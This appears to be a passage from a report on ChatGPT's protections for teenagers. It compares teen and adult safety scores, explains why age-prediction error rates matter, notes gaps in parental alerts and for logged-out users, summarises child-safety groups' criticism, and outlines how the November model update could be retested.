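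The August scores suggest that the teen rules make a difference. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the teen tests than on the adult ones in all three subjects that clearly overlap:

| Subject | Adult test | Under-18 test |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.934 | 0.987 |
| Sexual content | 0.914 | 0.971 |
| Gore | 0.765 | 0.872 |

It did so even though the rules for teenagers are stricter. The two groups of tests probably use different conversations, so the differences between their results do not measure exactly what a teenager loses by being misidentified. The differences are consistent with OpenAI's account that it trained the model to be more careful with teenagers.

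#### How often age prediction is wrong

OpenAI does not appear to have published an error rate for age prediction. A single accuracy figure would not be very informative. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to teenagers, and the system recognises 90 of them but wrongly flags 45 of the 900 adults. It classifies 94.5% of accounts correctly, but a system that treated everyone as an adult would get 90% right. For teen safety, the most important figure is the share of teenagers the system misses, which is 10% here. OpenAI would also need to give the share of adults the system wrongly restricts, because a system can catch more teenagers simply by flagging more people.

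The error rate also limits how many teenagers benefit from the November update. If 10% of teenagers have paid plans and ChatGPT treats 80% of them as under 18, only 8% of all teenagers get both GPT-6.2 and the teen rules.

Outside tests suggest that misses are a real problem, but they do not establish how often they occur. The system missed all of the Youth AI Safety Institute's adult-registered accounts, but those accounts were too new to be representative. In an earlier test, in November 2025, the Family Online Safety Institute used a simulated teen account to examine OpenAI's parental controls. It found delays before restrictions took effect and weaknesses in how OpenAI established users' ages, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. The test predates OpenAI's age prediction, so it is weak evidence about the current system.

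People can also use ChatGPT without logging in. In August, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed the detection of logged-out teenagers as an open question. Logged-out teenagers can't be on a paid plan, so they don't get the November model. They also have no account history for age prediction to use, so they probably don't get the teen rules either, unless OpenAI applies its safer default to everyone who is logged out.

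Even when ChatGPT has a teenager's age right, a parent's changes to settings may be delayed, and some affect only new conversations, according to OpenAI documentation cited by TechRepublic. If a parent changes a setting because of one long, worrying chat, the change may not affect that chat.

### Reactions and outside tests

The main reactions from child-safety groups date from October and concern ChatGPT for Teens as a whole. Tom Siegel, who runs the Youth AI Safety Institute, recommended that teenagers not use it for now (NPR, *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026). Fowler (2026) presents the institute's findings in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* and argues that OpenAI should limit ChatGPT to adults until it fixes the problems.

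OpenAI disputed the assessment and said the tests did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny. This objection is strongest for parental alerts, which start working on newly linked accounts only after a delay. It is weaker for the chatbot's replies, since the testers sent their messages through ordinary ChatGPT accounts, as a teenager would.

The November update could address some of this criticism, because a model that does better on emotional reliance should use less of the friend-like language the institute objected to. It would not fix the parental alerts, though. Fowler describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and wrote about self-harm for 15 minutes, but the linked parent received no alert.

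The October assessment appears to be the latest substantial outside test of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers, so nobody outside OpenAI seems to have checked the November gains. A retest would be fairly easy before December 23, when OpenAI removes GPT-5.6 Sol. If paid teen accounts offer a choice of models, a tester could send the same prompts to GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol from one account registered to a 13-year-old. The teen features would be the same each time, so consistent differences would come from the models.

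The institute's 201 crisis prompts would be a good first test of GPT-6.2, because they measure whether ChatGPT offers help. After the teen launch, 74% of replies offered help. GPT-6.2 would need to reach about 82% for the improvement to be statistically significant.
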